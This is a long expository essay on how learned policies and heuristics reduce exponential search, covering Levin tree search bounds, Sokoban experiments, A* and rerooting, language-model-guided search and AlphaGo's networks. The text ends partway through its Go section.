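# How far learned intuition can shrink search in games and theorem proving

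## Why search grows exponentially and what intuition could change

Tree search looks for a solution by trying each possible first step, then each possible second step after those, and so on until some sequence of steps reaches the goal. Chess programs have traditionally chosen their moves this way, and many theorem-proving programs work similarly. The number of sequences grows exponentially with their length, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from this about what intelligence can achieve. Some think hard problems require exponential search from anyone who attempts them, so a much smarter thinker gets only a little further than a dull one. Others think intelligence is largely the skill of avoiding search. Strong players and mathematicians never consider most of the possible sequences, and on this view stronger ones consider even fewer.

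### Search trees

Suppose two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. With four stones, the game can be played in five ways. With 10 stones there are 89 ways, with 20 there are 10,946, and with 31 there are more than two million. These possibilities form a search tree, with the starting position at the root, a branch for each legal move and a leaf wherever the game ends. The branching factor, b, is the number of options at each step, and the depth, d, is the number of steps to a solution. The full tree has about bᵈ leaves, so with ten options at each step, a solution twenty steps deep is one of about 10²⁰ sequences.

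A player can ignore the tree by knowing one rule, which is to leave the opponent a multiple of three stones, then take two when the opponent takes one and one when the opponent takes two. This rule provides both a perfect policy and a perfect value function, which programs usually have only in imperfect form. A policy gives each available step a probability of being the right one. A value function estimates how good a position is without searching further. In modern systems both are usually neural networks, and a program that plays directly from its network, without tree search, is called a raw network. Heuristic is the broader term for any rule, learned or hand-written, that guides a search without guaranteeing the answer.

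Even a mediocre guide can shrink a search greatly. If it can safely discard eight of the ten options at every step, the effective branching factor falls to two, and a twenty-step tree shrinks from 10²⁰ leaves to about a million. But the tree still grows exponentially with depth, and at forty steps it has about 10¹² leaves. Search is usually measured in node expansions, in each of which a program examines one position and generates its successors. A formula links the probabilities in a policy to the number of expansions, and Sokoban illustrates it well.

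Proof search also branches. To show that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n, it is enough to show that it is divisible by both 2 and 3. Each part can be attempted in many ways, such as induction, checking remainders, rewriting the algebra, or applying an earlier theorem, and only one of these has to work. Factoring the expression into (n − 1)n(n + 1) proves both parts at once, because any three consecutive whole numbers include a multiple of 3 and at least one even number. A prover can also introduce any intermediate statement, so the branching factor in mathematics has no fixed upper limit.

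An AND/OR tree has some branch points where at least one option must work and others where every option must work. Games have the same structure. To prove that the first player wins with four stones, we need only one good move at each of the first player's turns, but we have to cover every reply by the opponent. The proof therefore includes two of the five lines of play.

### The argument that search sets a ceiling

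A computer K times faster can search log K / log b steps deeper, where b is the number of options at each step. With ten options, a thousandfold speed-up adds only three steps. The pessimistic argument, which several writers have made, rests on this logarithm. The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern Branwen quotes at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as capable as the team that built it could then design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as capable as the team, which is 70% of the AI's own level. McDermott (2012), in *Theorem (informal statement)*, argued that there are no "extendible methods" unless P = NP. "Extendible methods" is the philosopher David Chalmers's term for ways of building AI that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. P = NP is the unproved and widely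 doubted claim that whenever a computer can check solutions quickly, it can also find them quickly.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) described a version of the argument, which he called the "intelligence fizzle", to dispute it. In this version, most search spaces are exponentially large, so an AI that invests work w in improving itself gains only log w. If it reinvests the gain, it reaches log(w + log w). If w is one million, the first figure is about 13.8 (in natural logarithms), and the reinvestment adds roughly 0.00001.

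Chess provides some evidence for the logarithm. Yudkowsky notes that as an unchanging chess program gets exponentially more computing power, its search depth increases linearly, and apparently so does its Elo rating, the standard scale of playing strength. A player rated D points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) points per game on average, counting a draw as half a point. With a 400-point gap, the stronger player should therefore average about 0.91 points per game, ten times the weaker player's score, whether they are beginners or champions.

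The words "unchanging program" matter because a better program can play stronger chess on slower hardware. Yudkowsky also compares Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, with the later program Deep Rybka 3. He puts Deep Blue at a rating of about 2,700 on 11.8 billion arithmetic operations a second and Deep Rybka at 3,202 on 2.4 billion. The comparison is rough, since the operation count leaves out much of the work done by Deep Blue's special chess chips, and the two ratings come from different pools of opponents. Still, faster hardware can't explain a gain of that size.

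Branwen replies to Naam that the argument depends on a chain of premises, most of them doubtful. Theorems and conjectures about hard problems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, while an agent in the world faces typical cases and can often use approximate answers. Theory also ignores constant factors, and a thinker with a large constant advantage can handle noticeably bigger problems before exponential growth makes them infeasible. He quotes the theorist Scott Aaronson as saying that dangerous machines would not need to solve every hard problem efficiently, only to have better imperfect heuristics than humans do. I agree, though Branwen also accepts that the exponential growth eventually sets in.

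### Invention as choice

The mathematician Henri Poincaré gave the opposing view in his 1908 essay *L'Invention Mathématique*. He observed that anyone can make new combinations of known mathematical entities, but most are worthless, and creating means not making the useless ones. "Invention is discernment, choice," he wrote. In a passage reprinted by The Marginalian (2012), he qualified the word "choice" because it suggests a shopper looking through samples one after another, and a lifetime would be too short to examine every combination that way. He thought the sterile combinations never even come before the inventor's mind.

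The qualification matters because rejecting bad candidates after generating them still requires examining every one, while never generating them makes the search tree smaller. Poincaré relied on introspection, though, which cannot show whether bad ideas never formed or formed and vanished unnoticed.

In the mid-1950s, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that used selective generation to look for proofs of propositional logic theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. They contrasted it with the "British Museum algorithm", which generates every proof from the axioms, shortest first, until it reaches the desired theorem. That procedure finds a proof whenever one exists, but takes impractically long if the proof has more than a few steps. The Logic Theorist instead worked backwards from the theorem, looking for axioms and earlier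 results of a similar form and turning the difference into a smaller problem. This made running times usable, but the program was no longer guaranteed to find a proof.

Twenty years later, Newell and Simon generalized from this experience in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They described a problem as a test for solutions and a generator of candidates. A system with limited resources shows intelligence to the extent that it generates real solutions early, which means "making wise choices of what to do next". Their simplest example is the equation AX + B = CX + D. A program could try random values of X, but a better one subtracts CX and B from both sides and divides by A − C, with a branching factor of one.

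Newell and Simon argued that a system can search intelligently only if solutions are not randomly distributed, the system can detect the pattern, and its solution generator acts on what it detects. Without a pattern, one system could outperform another only by luck. They cited evidence that chess grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, while programs of the time searched trees of a million, and they estimated that a master recognises around 50,000 board patterns.

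Newell and Simon said that selectivity usually lowers the rate of branching and so only postpones the exponential explosion, except in highly structured cases like the algebra. Their forecast for chess turned out poorly: they judged brute-force search an unpromising route, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov with something close to it. But the match also supports their analysis, because, as Yudkowsky points out, Kasparov stayed competitive while examining about two moves a second. Yudkowsky gives Deep Blue's rate as two billion, which looks like a mistake for the commonly cited 200 million, but even the lower figure is about 100 million times Kasparov's rate.

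Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence extends the idea beyond games. He defines improved intelligence as hitting a narrower target in a search space, with less computation and across more domains. In these terms, both camps accept that search grows as bᵈ, but they disagree about how close to one a good guide can bring b, and whether it can keep b there as problems get deeper.

### Gödel's letter

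In *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, the logician Gödel (1956) asked how far the search could shrink in principle. He considered a machine that takes a logical formula and a number n and decides whether the formula has a proof n symbols long. He defined φ(n) as the number of steps the best such machine needs on the hardest formula. If φ(n) grew only like n, or even n², Gödel wrote, machines could entirely replace the mathematician's thinking on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. A mathematician could pick a large n, and if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the question.

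Gödel considered such slow growth quite possible. With an alphabet of 30 symbols there are N = 30ⁿ strings of length n to try, so a machine that needs only about n steps cuts the work from N to log N. He gave an example of a reduction that large: deciding whether a number leaves the same remainder as some perfect square when divided by a given prime. The law of quadratic reciprocity makes it unnecessary to try the squares one by one. He also wondered how quickly a number could be tested for primality, and in 2002 Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a method whose running time grows as a fixed power of the number of digits.

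The letter came to light only in the late 1980s. Urquhart (2010), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, argues that its question can be seen as the first formulation of P versus NP, which is still open. Gödel was asking for a guarantee on every formula, which a learned guide does not offer. In Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), Lance Fortnow distinguishes the formal conjecture from the practical hope that P versus NP also stands for, about what people can compute. He thinks AI and other advances already deliver most of the benefits of P = NP while cryptographic codes stay unbroken. That fits Newell and Simon's conditions rather well, since code designers work hard to leave no usable pattern.

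### Good answers, correct answers and proofs

Arguments about search often conflate three tasks. A salesman who must visit every city on a list may want a good route, the shortest route, or proof that no shorter route exists. Branwen reports that by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. The largest instance he lists as fully solved has 85,900 cities. Even the 0.0474% figure depends on a proof, because without a proven lower limit on the length, nobody could know how far the route might be from the shortest.

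Intuition can in principle remove all the search from the first two tasks. A lucky or brilliant guess might be the shortest tour. Proof has a cost of its own, the certificate: the record that must exist to establish that an answer is correct. In the game with 31 stones, a perfect player takes one stone and never has to think ahead. But a proof that lists the lines of play must cover two possible replies in each of ten rounds, which makes 1,024 lines out of 2,178,309. No improvement in the player's judgement shortens that list. (Storing positions helps enormously in this toy game, which has only about thirty of them; chess and Go are far less forgiving.)

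A change of representation, however, can shorten the search. The rule about multiples of three can be proved in a few lines for piles of every size. Newell and Simon's example is the problem of covering a checkerboard with 31 dominoes after two diagonally opposite corners have been cut off. Trying all the arrangements would take "heavenly patience". But the missing squares have the same colour and every domino covers one square of each colour, so no covering exists. Newell and Simon conceded that changing the representation may only move the search into the space of possible representations.

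In ordinary theorem proving, a successful search produces a proof that can be checked. Lean, a proof assistant in which people and programs write proofs as code, checks every step and rejects mistakes, so a learned guide to the search can be very unreliable without endangering correctness. In a game, however, a program may play the right move every time without anyone being able to prove that its moves are right.

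### Proven and observed limits

Irreducible search is search that no guide can remove. Some searches are proven to be irreducible. For example, opening a combination lock that gives no feedback requires trying about half of all combinations on average, regardless of the order. For most interesting problems, the limit is only an observation that no known method does better. The same distinction between proven and observed limits applies to Stephen Wolfram's "computational irreducibility", the idea that the only way to find out what some processes do is to run them.

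Proven lower bounds tend to be weak. Gödel said one could show that φ(n) grows at least in proportion to n, and Samuel Buss presented a proof in 1992, according to the editors' notes to another translation of Gödel's letter. A linear bound is far below an exponential one. Stronger bounds are hard to prove because they must cover every possible algorithm, including those that do nothing like search. A recent article claimed to show that SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies a logical formula, needs essentially exhaustive search. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, replied that the article makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible SAT algorithms and falls far short of a proof.

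### Where the search can be measured

The nine cases range from puzzles and games to formal proof, and each bears on a different part of the dispute. Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, has a single player and solutions that are easy to check. Checkers and Othello let us compare playing well with proving the result of perfect play. 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, is included because its limits concern the worst case, where a guide trained on typical examples has no guarantee of working.

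| Case | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Sokoban | Node expansions under guides of different quality |
| Go | Elo of a raw network and of the same network with search |
| Chess | Playing strength with little or no search |
| Checkers and Othello | Search needed for strong play and for proof |
| Automated provers | Theorems proved with and without learned selection of lemmas and clauses |
| Neural proof search | Theorems proved for a given number of attempts |
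| Olympiad geometry | Problems solved with learned and hand-written heuristics |
| Open problems | Attempts and computing effort behind new proofs |
| 3-SAT | Growth of worst-case running time with the number of variables |

These measures are not interchangeable. An Elo gain can be converted into a reduction in search only by measuring how many more positions the weaker program must examine to match the stronger one. The number of theorems proved depends on how hard the test set is. Counting node expansions leaves out the computation needed to run and train a learned guide. Each call to a large network takes far longer than applying a hand-written rule, and some networks learned from millions of earlier searches.

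## Sokoban: how the quality of a guide sets the amount of search

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a warehouse keeper pushes boxes around a grid until every box stands on a marked square. The keeper can push only one box at a time and cannot pull. A box pushed into a corner can never be moved again, so a single push can make a level unsolvable long before this becomes apparent. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means that a fast method for every level would also give a fast method for every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, including SAT. The game involves no chance, so researchers can give the same levels to different guides and compare how many nodes the search expands with each.

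### Levin tree search

*Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) introduced Levin tree search, adapted from a method that Leonid Levin published in 1973. The algorithm keeps a list of the positions it has generated but not yet expanded, and always expands the one with the lowest d/π. Here d is the number of moves from the start, and π is the probability of the path to that position, which is the product of the probabilities that a policy gives to each move along it.

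Suppose three successive moves have probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. Their path has a π of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36 and a cost of 3/0.36, or about 8.3. An alternative first move with a probability of 0.1 has a cost of 1/0.1, or 10. The algorithm follows the promising path to its third move first, but it soon returns to try the unlikely move.

The formula has to include depth because a search that always expanded the most probable position could follow an endless sequence of forced moves. Each forced move has probability one, so the path would never become less probable, and the search would never reach a solution elsewhere with a slightly lower probability.

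The algorithm is guaranteed to reach a solution at depth d with path probability π after at most 1 + d/π expansions. This version of the bound comes from *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2023); the original counted depth slightly differently. To prove it, let c = d/π be the solution's cost. Costs never fall along a path, so every position the algorithm expands before the solution has cost at most c, and these positions form a tree. Let the leaves of this tree have depths dᵢ and probabilities πᵢ. Every position except the root lies on the path to some leaf, so the tree has at most 1 + Σdᵢ positions. Each dᵢ is at most cπᵢ, so this total is at most 1 + cΣπᵢ. The root has probability one and every position divides its probability among its successors, so the leaf probabilities sum to at most one. The tree therefore has at most 1 + c positions.

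*Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* (Orseau and Lelis, 2021) proves that no algorithm can do much better than d/π expansions in the worst case. Suppose the start opens onto several corridors, to which the policy gives probabilities πᵢ that add up to one, and an algorithm has explored dᵢ steps into each. An adversary picks the corridor with the smallest ratio dᵢ/πᵢ and hides the solution two steps past the point the algorithm has reached. If that smallest ratio is r, the algorithm has already made Σdᵢ expansions, which is at least rΣπᵢ = r. Since the solution is at depth d = dᵢ + 2 in a corridor with probability π = πᵢ, the algorithm has made at least (d − 2)/π expansions without finding it.

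According to the theorem, every algorithm has some puzzles like this. A particular Sokoban level may be much easier, especially if the program has information that the policy lacks.

### From surprise to branching factor

The bound turns the quality of a policy into an effective branching factor. Information theory measures the surprise of an event with probability p as log₂(1/p) bits, so a move that the policy rates at 0.5 carries one bit and a move rated at 0.25 carries two. If the moves of the solution carry h bits on average, then 1/π equals 2 to the power hd, and the bound becomes

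1 + d × (2ʰ)ᵈ.

The effective branching factor is 2ʰ, ignoring the extra factor of d, which matters little beside the exponential. An uninformed policy that spreads its probability evenly over b moves has a surprise of log₂ b bits per step, so its effective branching factor is b. A policy that gives the right move a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of 0.15 bits per step and an effective branching factor of 1.11.

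Take a puzzle with 30 options at each step. At depth 20 it has about 3.5 × 10²⁹ paths.

| Probability of the right step | Expansions at depth 20, at most | Expansions at depth 200, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁶² |
| 0.9 | 165 | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.99 | 25 | 1,500 |

At depth 20, even the policy that is right half the time removes nearly all of the search, and the 0.9 policy makes the puzzle trivial. At depth 200, the 0.9 policy again needs a large search. With a fixed error rate, search still grows exponentially with depth, though with a smaller base. To avoid exponential growth, a policy's error per step would have to shrink in proportion to 1/d as solutions grow longer.

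Intermediate goals reduce the exponent instead. If the 200 steps consist of ten stages of 20 steps each, and the program can recognise when it has finished a stage, it can search each stage separately. The 0.9 policy then needs about 10 × 165 = 1,650 expansions instead of 3 × 10¹¹. The 0.99 policy needs roughly as many without stages. But at 2,000 steps, the 0.99 policy without stages needs about 10¹² expansions, while the 0.9 policy with a hundred stages needs 16,500.

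The arithmetic assumes that finishing one stage never interferes with the next. This is often false in Sokoban, because a box on its goal square can block the others.

The average also doesn't show how much one bad prediction can increase the bound. If a policy gives the right move a probability of 0.9 at each of twenty steps, the bound is 165. Lowering that probability to 0.001 at just one step raises the bound to about 148,000.

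### A thousand levels

In 2018, Orseau and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,000 computer-generated levels, each a ten-by-ten grid with four boxes. They trained a neural network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each box on a goal square and for finishing the level. The network solved about 65% of the levels without search, when it sampled one sequence of moves per level. The researchers then froze the network and used it as the policy for several kinds of search.

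For comparison, they ran LAMA, a classical planner. Such planners derive heuristics from a formal description of the possible actions and the goal, without any training.

| Method | Levels solved | Total expansions | Average solution length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levin tree search, uniform policy (up to 100,000 expansions per level) | 88 | 94.4 million | 19 |
| Up to 200 sampled attempts per level | 881 | 5.8 million | 48 |
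| Levin tree search, learned policy | 1,000 | 6.6 million | 40 |
| The same with 1% noise | 1,000 | 5.0 million | 40 |
| LAMA | 1,000 | 3.2 million | 52 |

The learned policy did far better than the uniform one, but the planner LAMA needed half as many expansions in total. Levin tree search's expansions were spread very unevenly across the levels. It solved 95% of them with fewer than 160,000 expansions, or about 168 per level. For a 40-move solution, 168 expansions correspond to an effective branching factor of about 1.14, in a game with four possible moves. Discarding repeated positions also helps, though the uniform policy did poorly even with it. The remaining 50 levels took nearly 98% of the expansions, and two of them alone took about 3.9 million. Without those two, Levin tree search needed fewer expansions than LAMA, 2.7 million compared with 3.1 million.

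The formula predicts this pattern for a policy with blind spots. The network had learned only from levels it could already solve by playing, so it had never seen a solution to the hardest ones. The noise experiment supports this explanation. Mixing 1% of random choice into the policy guarantees every move a probability of at least 0.0025, so no single misjudgement can multiply the bound by more than 400. The mixing itself raises the bound by at most a factor of 1.5 over 40 moves. As expected, the easy levels took slightly more search with noise, and the hardest ones took much less.

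Sampling solved fewer than 90% of levels even with 200 attempts at each, although it used the same network. When a great many improbable paths lead to a goal, sampling can find one exponentially sooner than systematic search, because the bound on systematic search depends on the probability of a single solution path. Sokoban levels evidently do not have enough such paths.

The expansion counts leave out training, which took 3.5 billion steps, about 500 times as many as the whole test. LAMA needed no training. But an exhaustive search of one level would reach a depth of only 16 moves in 3.5 billion steps, and the network can reuse what it learned on any number of levels.

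### Adding an estimate of the distance

Unlike a policy, a value function for a single-player puzzle usually estimates the number of moves still to go, h, which researchers call the heuristic. The standard search algorithm, A*, adds h to the number of moves already made, g, and expands the position with the lowest sum. If h never overestimates, A* returns a shortest solution. Weighted A* multiplies h by a number such as 1.5. It usually finds a solution sooner, but the solution may be longer.

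Orseau and Lelis combined a policy and a heuristic in policy-guided heuristic search. The simplest version ranks positions by (g + h)/π, lowest first, where g is the number of moves made so far, h is the heuristic's estimate of the moves remaining, and π is the probability the policy assigns to the sequence of moves leading to the position. If h never overestimates, the guaranteed upper limit on the amount of search is at least as good as the one for the policy alone.

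A bolder version also estimates the probability of the remaining moves, which π leaves out. After ten moves (g), with an estimated twenty to go (h), the complete path is three times as long, so its probability should be around π³. The algorithm therefore divides g + h by π to the power 1 + h/g. This version loses the guarantee that the heuristic cannot make the search worse, but it gives a much better estimate of the search needed to finish the path.

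Orseau and Lelis trained all their guides from scratch. Each program tried 50,000 Sokoban levels with a limit of 2,000 expansions per level, learned from the solutions it found, and doubled the limit whenever a full pass through the levels solved no new ones. On 1,000 test levels, the bolder version averaged 1,522 expansions, Levin tree search 2,640 and weighted A* 3,729. All three solved every level, while a form of Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the strongest Go programs, solved 229.

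The ranking changed with the puzzle. On a five-by-five sliding-tile puzzle, the policy alone solved 9 of 1,000 problems, while weighted A* and the bolder combined search solved all of them. On path-drawing puzzles from the video game *The Witness*, Levin tree search averaged 520 expansions and weighted A* averaged 18,345. It is easy to learn which move to play in some puzzles and how far away the solution is in others, and the combined search handled both kinds.

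The bound also serves as a training target. A program can adjust a policy to minimize the sum of d/π over solved puzzles, instead of only teaching it to imitate good moves. In 2023, Orseau and colleagues did this with a policy made of many small predictors, each of which uses a few squares near the keeper as input. The policy multiplies their probabilities, so a low probability from any one predictor nearly rules out a move. This reduced the search to 2,132 expansions and about an eighth of a second per Sokoban level.

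Accepting longer solutions can greatly reduce search. On Rubik's cube, a similar policy needed 498 expansions on average to find solutions of about 82 turns. That is an effective branching factor of 1.08, although twelve turns are possible at each step. DeepCubeA, an earlier neural system, used around 600,000 expansions, but it searched for nearly the shortest solutions, which averaged 21.5 turns.

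### When an almost perfect heuristic is not enough

A heuristic whose error stays constant can keep search from growing exponentially with the distance to the goal. In a puzzle where every move is reversible, only one route leads to each position, and the goal is d moves away, a player who goes k moves in a wrong direction ends up d + k moves from the goal. If the heuristic is always c moves too low, it estimates that distance as d + k − c. A* must then follow the detour only while k + (d + k − c) is less than d, which means while k is less than c/2. This limit doesn't depend on d, so the search grows only in proportion to d.

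An error that grows with the distance is far worse. If the heuristic is 10% too low, A* must follow every detour shorter than d/19, where d is the distance to the goal. With 30 options at each step and a goal 200 moves away, that includes all detours of up to ten moves, of which there are more than 5 × 10¹⁴. A proportional error in a heuristic thus has much the same effect as a fixed error rate in a policy.

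Helmert and Röger's *How Good is Almost Perfect?* (2007) reviews the older theory behind the optimistic half of this argument. Ira Pohl proved in 1977 that search grows linearly when the error is constant. John Gaschnig showed that it stays polynomial if the error grows only logarithmically, and Judea Pearl extended both results from the worst case to the average case in 1984. These results assume a single goal and a single route to each position, and common planning problems violate at least the second assumption.

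Helmert and Röger therefore asked what happens when many routes lead to the same position. In Gripper, one of their examples, a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. With 16 balls, the shortest plan has 47 steps. Even if the heuristic is only one step too low, A* must expand 5,046,269 states, about half of those the robot can reach. If it is three steps too low, A* must expand practically all of them. The robot can carry the balls in any order, so very many arrangements lie on some shortest plan, and the number of states more than doubles with each extra ball.

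The result applies only to finding shortest plans. A* has to examine all those states to prove that no shorter plan exists. Planners that accept any plan solve the whole standard set of 20 Gripper problems in a few milliseconds. For optimal planning, Helmert and Röger recommend changing other parts of the search, for instance by treating interchangeable balls as identical, because improving the heuristic further gains almost nothing until it is perfect.

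### Rerooting

Levin tree search cannot take advantage of a puzzle that splits into stages, because every position after a difficult first stage still carries the low probability of the moves that led there. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024), in *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, solved this by starting a new Levin search, in effect, at every position the program visits. A second guide, the rerooter, gives each position a weight, and each search receives a share of the expansions in proportion to the weight of its starting position.

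Their opening example is a binary tree of depth 100 with one solution among its 2¹⁰⁰ leaves. The tree has 1,000 marked positions halfway down, one of which leads to the solution. An ordinary Levin search cannot use the marks, so it needs at least 2⁹⁹ expansions in the worst case. A program that first finds the marked positions and then searches below each of them needs about 1,001 × 2⁵¹ expansions, some 280 billion times fewer.

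In the general bound, the stage that needs the most search determines the total, whereas ordinary Levin tree search multiplies the difficulties of all the stages together. The search each stage needs is its own d/π, counted from where the stage begins, times W/w, where w is the weight of the stage's starting point and W is the total weight of all positions visited. In the best case, q well-placed restarts reduce a search of T expansions to the order of q times the q-th root of T. With four restarts, a trillion expansions would become roughly 4,000.

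The speed-up depends on how few false signals the rerooter gives. In the ten-stage example, a perfect rerooter puts weight only on the ten starting points, and the bound is again about 1,650. If 90 other positions look just as much like the start of a new stage, the bound rises to about 16,500, still far below 3 × 10¹¹. But if the number of misleading positions grows as fast as the tree, the speed-up disappears.

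Orseau and colleagues proved that when any of q marked positions might lead to the solution, every algorithm must search below a substantial share of them, so better engineering cannot avoid this extra work. They also show how to adjust the weights so that, even with a useless rerooter, the guarantee stays within a logarithmic factor of the ordinary one.

They illustrated the method on a single Sokoban level, with a 25-move solution and a policy that gave almost no guidance. The ordinary upper bound for finding that solution was 195,879,469 expansions. With a rerooter that gave extra weight to positions where the keeper had just pushed a box onto a goal square, a simulation solved the level in 1,853 expansions. The comparison favors the method because it compares an actual run with an upper bound, on a level designed to show the effect.

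That rerooter was written by hand. *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Tuero, Buro and colleagues, 2026) introduces automatic ones and tests them on several games. One favours positions that a learned heuristic estimates are close to the goal. Another groups positions into clusters, such as all those with the player in the same room, and favours the smaller clusters. A third adds the weights from the first two.

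In BoulderDash, where the player collects keys and diamonds to open an exit, the combined rerooter solved all 100 test levels with an average of 93 expansions. Plain Levin tree search solved 10, with an average of about 195,000. Part of this gap came from training, where methods that ran out of time ended up with poor policies. The gain was much smaller on the Sokoban test, where search took 1,736 expansions with the combined rerooter and 1,914 with no rerooter. Each rerooter used alone did worse than none, and weighted A* needed only 1,201 expansions. Tuero and colleagues suspect this is because Sokoban positions do not fall into clear clusters. The combined rerooter still made training on Sokoban faster.

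A more direct approach is to generate the intermediate goals. Tuero, Buro and Lelis (2025), in *Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals*, trained a program to propose them, using the search trees of both failed and successful attempts. The proposals helped on moderately complex levels but were fragile. In the 2026 experiments, irrelevant dirt filled 30% of each BoulderDash level, and the subgoal method solved 11 of 10,000 training levels before time ran out, while the combined rerooter solved all of them. The subgoal method probably failed because its network used its capacity to reproduce the dirt. In theorem proving, lemmas can serve as intermediate goals, and a prover has the same difficulty telling the useful ones from the rest.

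### Language models as the policy

A language model is already a policy, because it assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) applied Levin tree search to trees in which each branch is a "thought", a short piece of reasoning. Earlier methods queried the model again to rate each thought. Levin tree search reuses the probabilities the model assigned when it generated the thought, which leaves more of a small search budget for exploring.

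The guarantee is weaker here because the bound covers only the tree of sampled thoughts. A model can continue a text in too many ways to list, so the program samples at most three thoughts at each point. If the model never samples a necessary step, the search cannot find it, whatever order it follows. The probability of a thought is also the product of the probabilities of its words, so an unusual phrasing lowers it as much as an unusual idea does.

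Pendurkar and Sharon compared Levin tree search with a guided depth-first search, which follows the best-rated thought down to an answer before considering alternatives. They used small open models with one to eight billion parameters. With the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Levin tree search solved 70% of a set of logic puzzles, compared with 49% for depth-first search, and 29% of block-stacking problems with four-step solutions, compared with 19%. Both methods scored 47% on sorting short lists. On block-stacking problems with twelve-step solutions, Levin tree search solved 6.5% and depth-first search solved none.

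These programs stop at the first complete answer, whether it is right or wrong, so in these tests a wrong answer rated as very likely could end the search. A Sokoban program can check whether every box is on a goal square, so a poor policy only makes its search take longer.

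## Go: from AlphaGo to KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A connected group of stones leaves the board when the opponent occupies every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts the branching factor at about 250 and the length of a game at about 150 moves. The full tree therefore has around 10³⁶⁰ leaves, compared with about 10¹²⁴ for chess, which has a branching factor of about 35 and games of about 80 moves.

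Size alone does not explain why Go resisted older programs, since nobody can search the whole chess tree either. Chess programs look some moves ahead and then apply an evaluation function, and even counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning. Nobody managed to write a comparable function for Go. A stone's worth depends on whether its group will survive, and that may depend on a fight dozens of moves later. (Theory offers no shortcut for boards of every size: *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History*, a 2026 paper of that title, proves one version of the problem complete for exponential space.)

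Before 2016, the best programs evaluated a position by playing many quick, partly random games from it to the end and averaging the results. Each of these games, called a rollout, reaches the full depth of the tree but never branches. Pachi, the strongest open-source program of the time, simulated 100,000 games per move and played at the level of a good amateur.

### AlphaGo's two networks

DeepMind's AlphaGo added a policy network and a value network. The researchers trained the policy network on about 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's next move. On new positions it chose the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. A copy of the network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. Without any search, this copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, which simulated 100,000 games for each move.

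The value network predicts the winner from a board position. The first attempt to train it failed because successive positions in a game are nearly identical and share one result, so the network memorised games and did poorly on new ones. The researchers then generated 30 million self-play games and took one position from each. A single evaluation by the resulting network was almost as accurate as rollouts played with the strong policy network, and used 1/15,000 of the computation.

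The policy network cuts the breadth of the tree by concentrating the search on a few of the roughly 250 legal moves. The value network cuts the depth by letting the program stop at a position and estimate the result.

### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaGo combined the networks in Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree through thousands of simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows stored moves to the edge of the tree. The value network and a rollout each evaluate the position reached, and the program averages the two results. It then updates the average evaluation of every move along the path. When a new position is added to the tree, the policy network gives each legal move a probability, which the search uses as that move's prior. After the last simulation, the program plays the move it has visited most.

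At each step, a simulation follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average evaluation of the move so far, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P(a) is the move's prior, N(a) is its visit count, and N is the total visit count for all moves in that position. The constant c, which was 5 in AlphaGo, sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for moves with a high prior and shrinks as the search visits them.

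Take a position with three legal moves and a budget of 1,600 simulations, and give every move a starting evaluation of zero.

| Move | Prior | Visits if all three evaluate to 0 | Visits if C evaluates to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1,440 | 360 |
| B | 0.09 | 145 | 35 |
| C | 0.01 | 15 | 1,205 |

When the evaluations are equal, the visits divide in proportion to the priors. A move with prior P gets its first visit after about 1/P simulations, which for C is about 100. If C then proves much better than A and B, most later visits go to it. But a move with a prior of one in 10,000 would need about 10,000 simulations to get a first visit, so this search would never try it. In a real Go position, most legal moves have tiny priors, so a guided search of 1,600 simulations can follow the plausible lines far deeper than two moves. Looking at every possibility just two moves ahead would take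 62,500 positions.

The reciprocal of the prior also appeared in the bound for Levin tree search. In Go it carries no guarantee, because in the middle of a game a program has only its own evaluations and cannot check whether it has reached a solution.

### What each part contributed

Silver and colleagues measured the parts by removing them one at a time and playing a tournament with five seconds per move.

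| Version of AlphaGo | Elo |
|---|---|
| Complete program on one machine | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without rollouts | 2,177 |
| Without the policy network | 2,077 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |

Removing the policy network weakened the program most, even though the program fell back on a simpler policy based on small patterns of stones. Search added 1,373 Elo points to the strength of the policy network alone.

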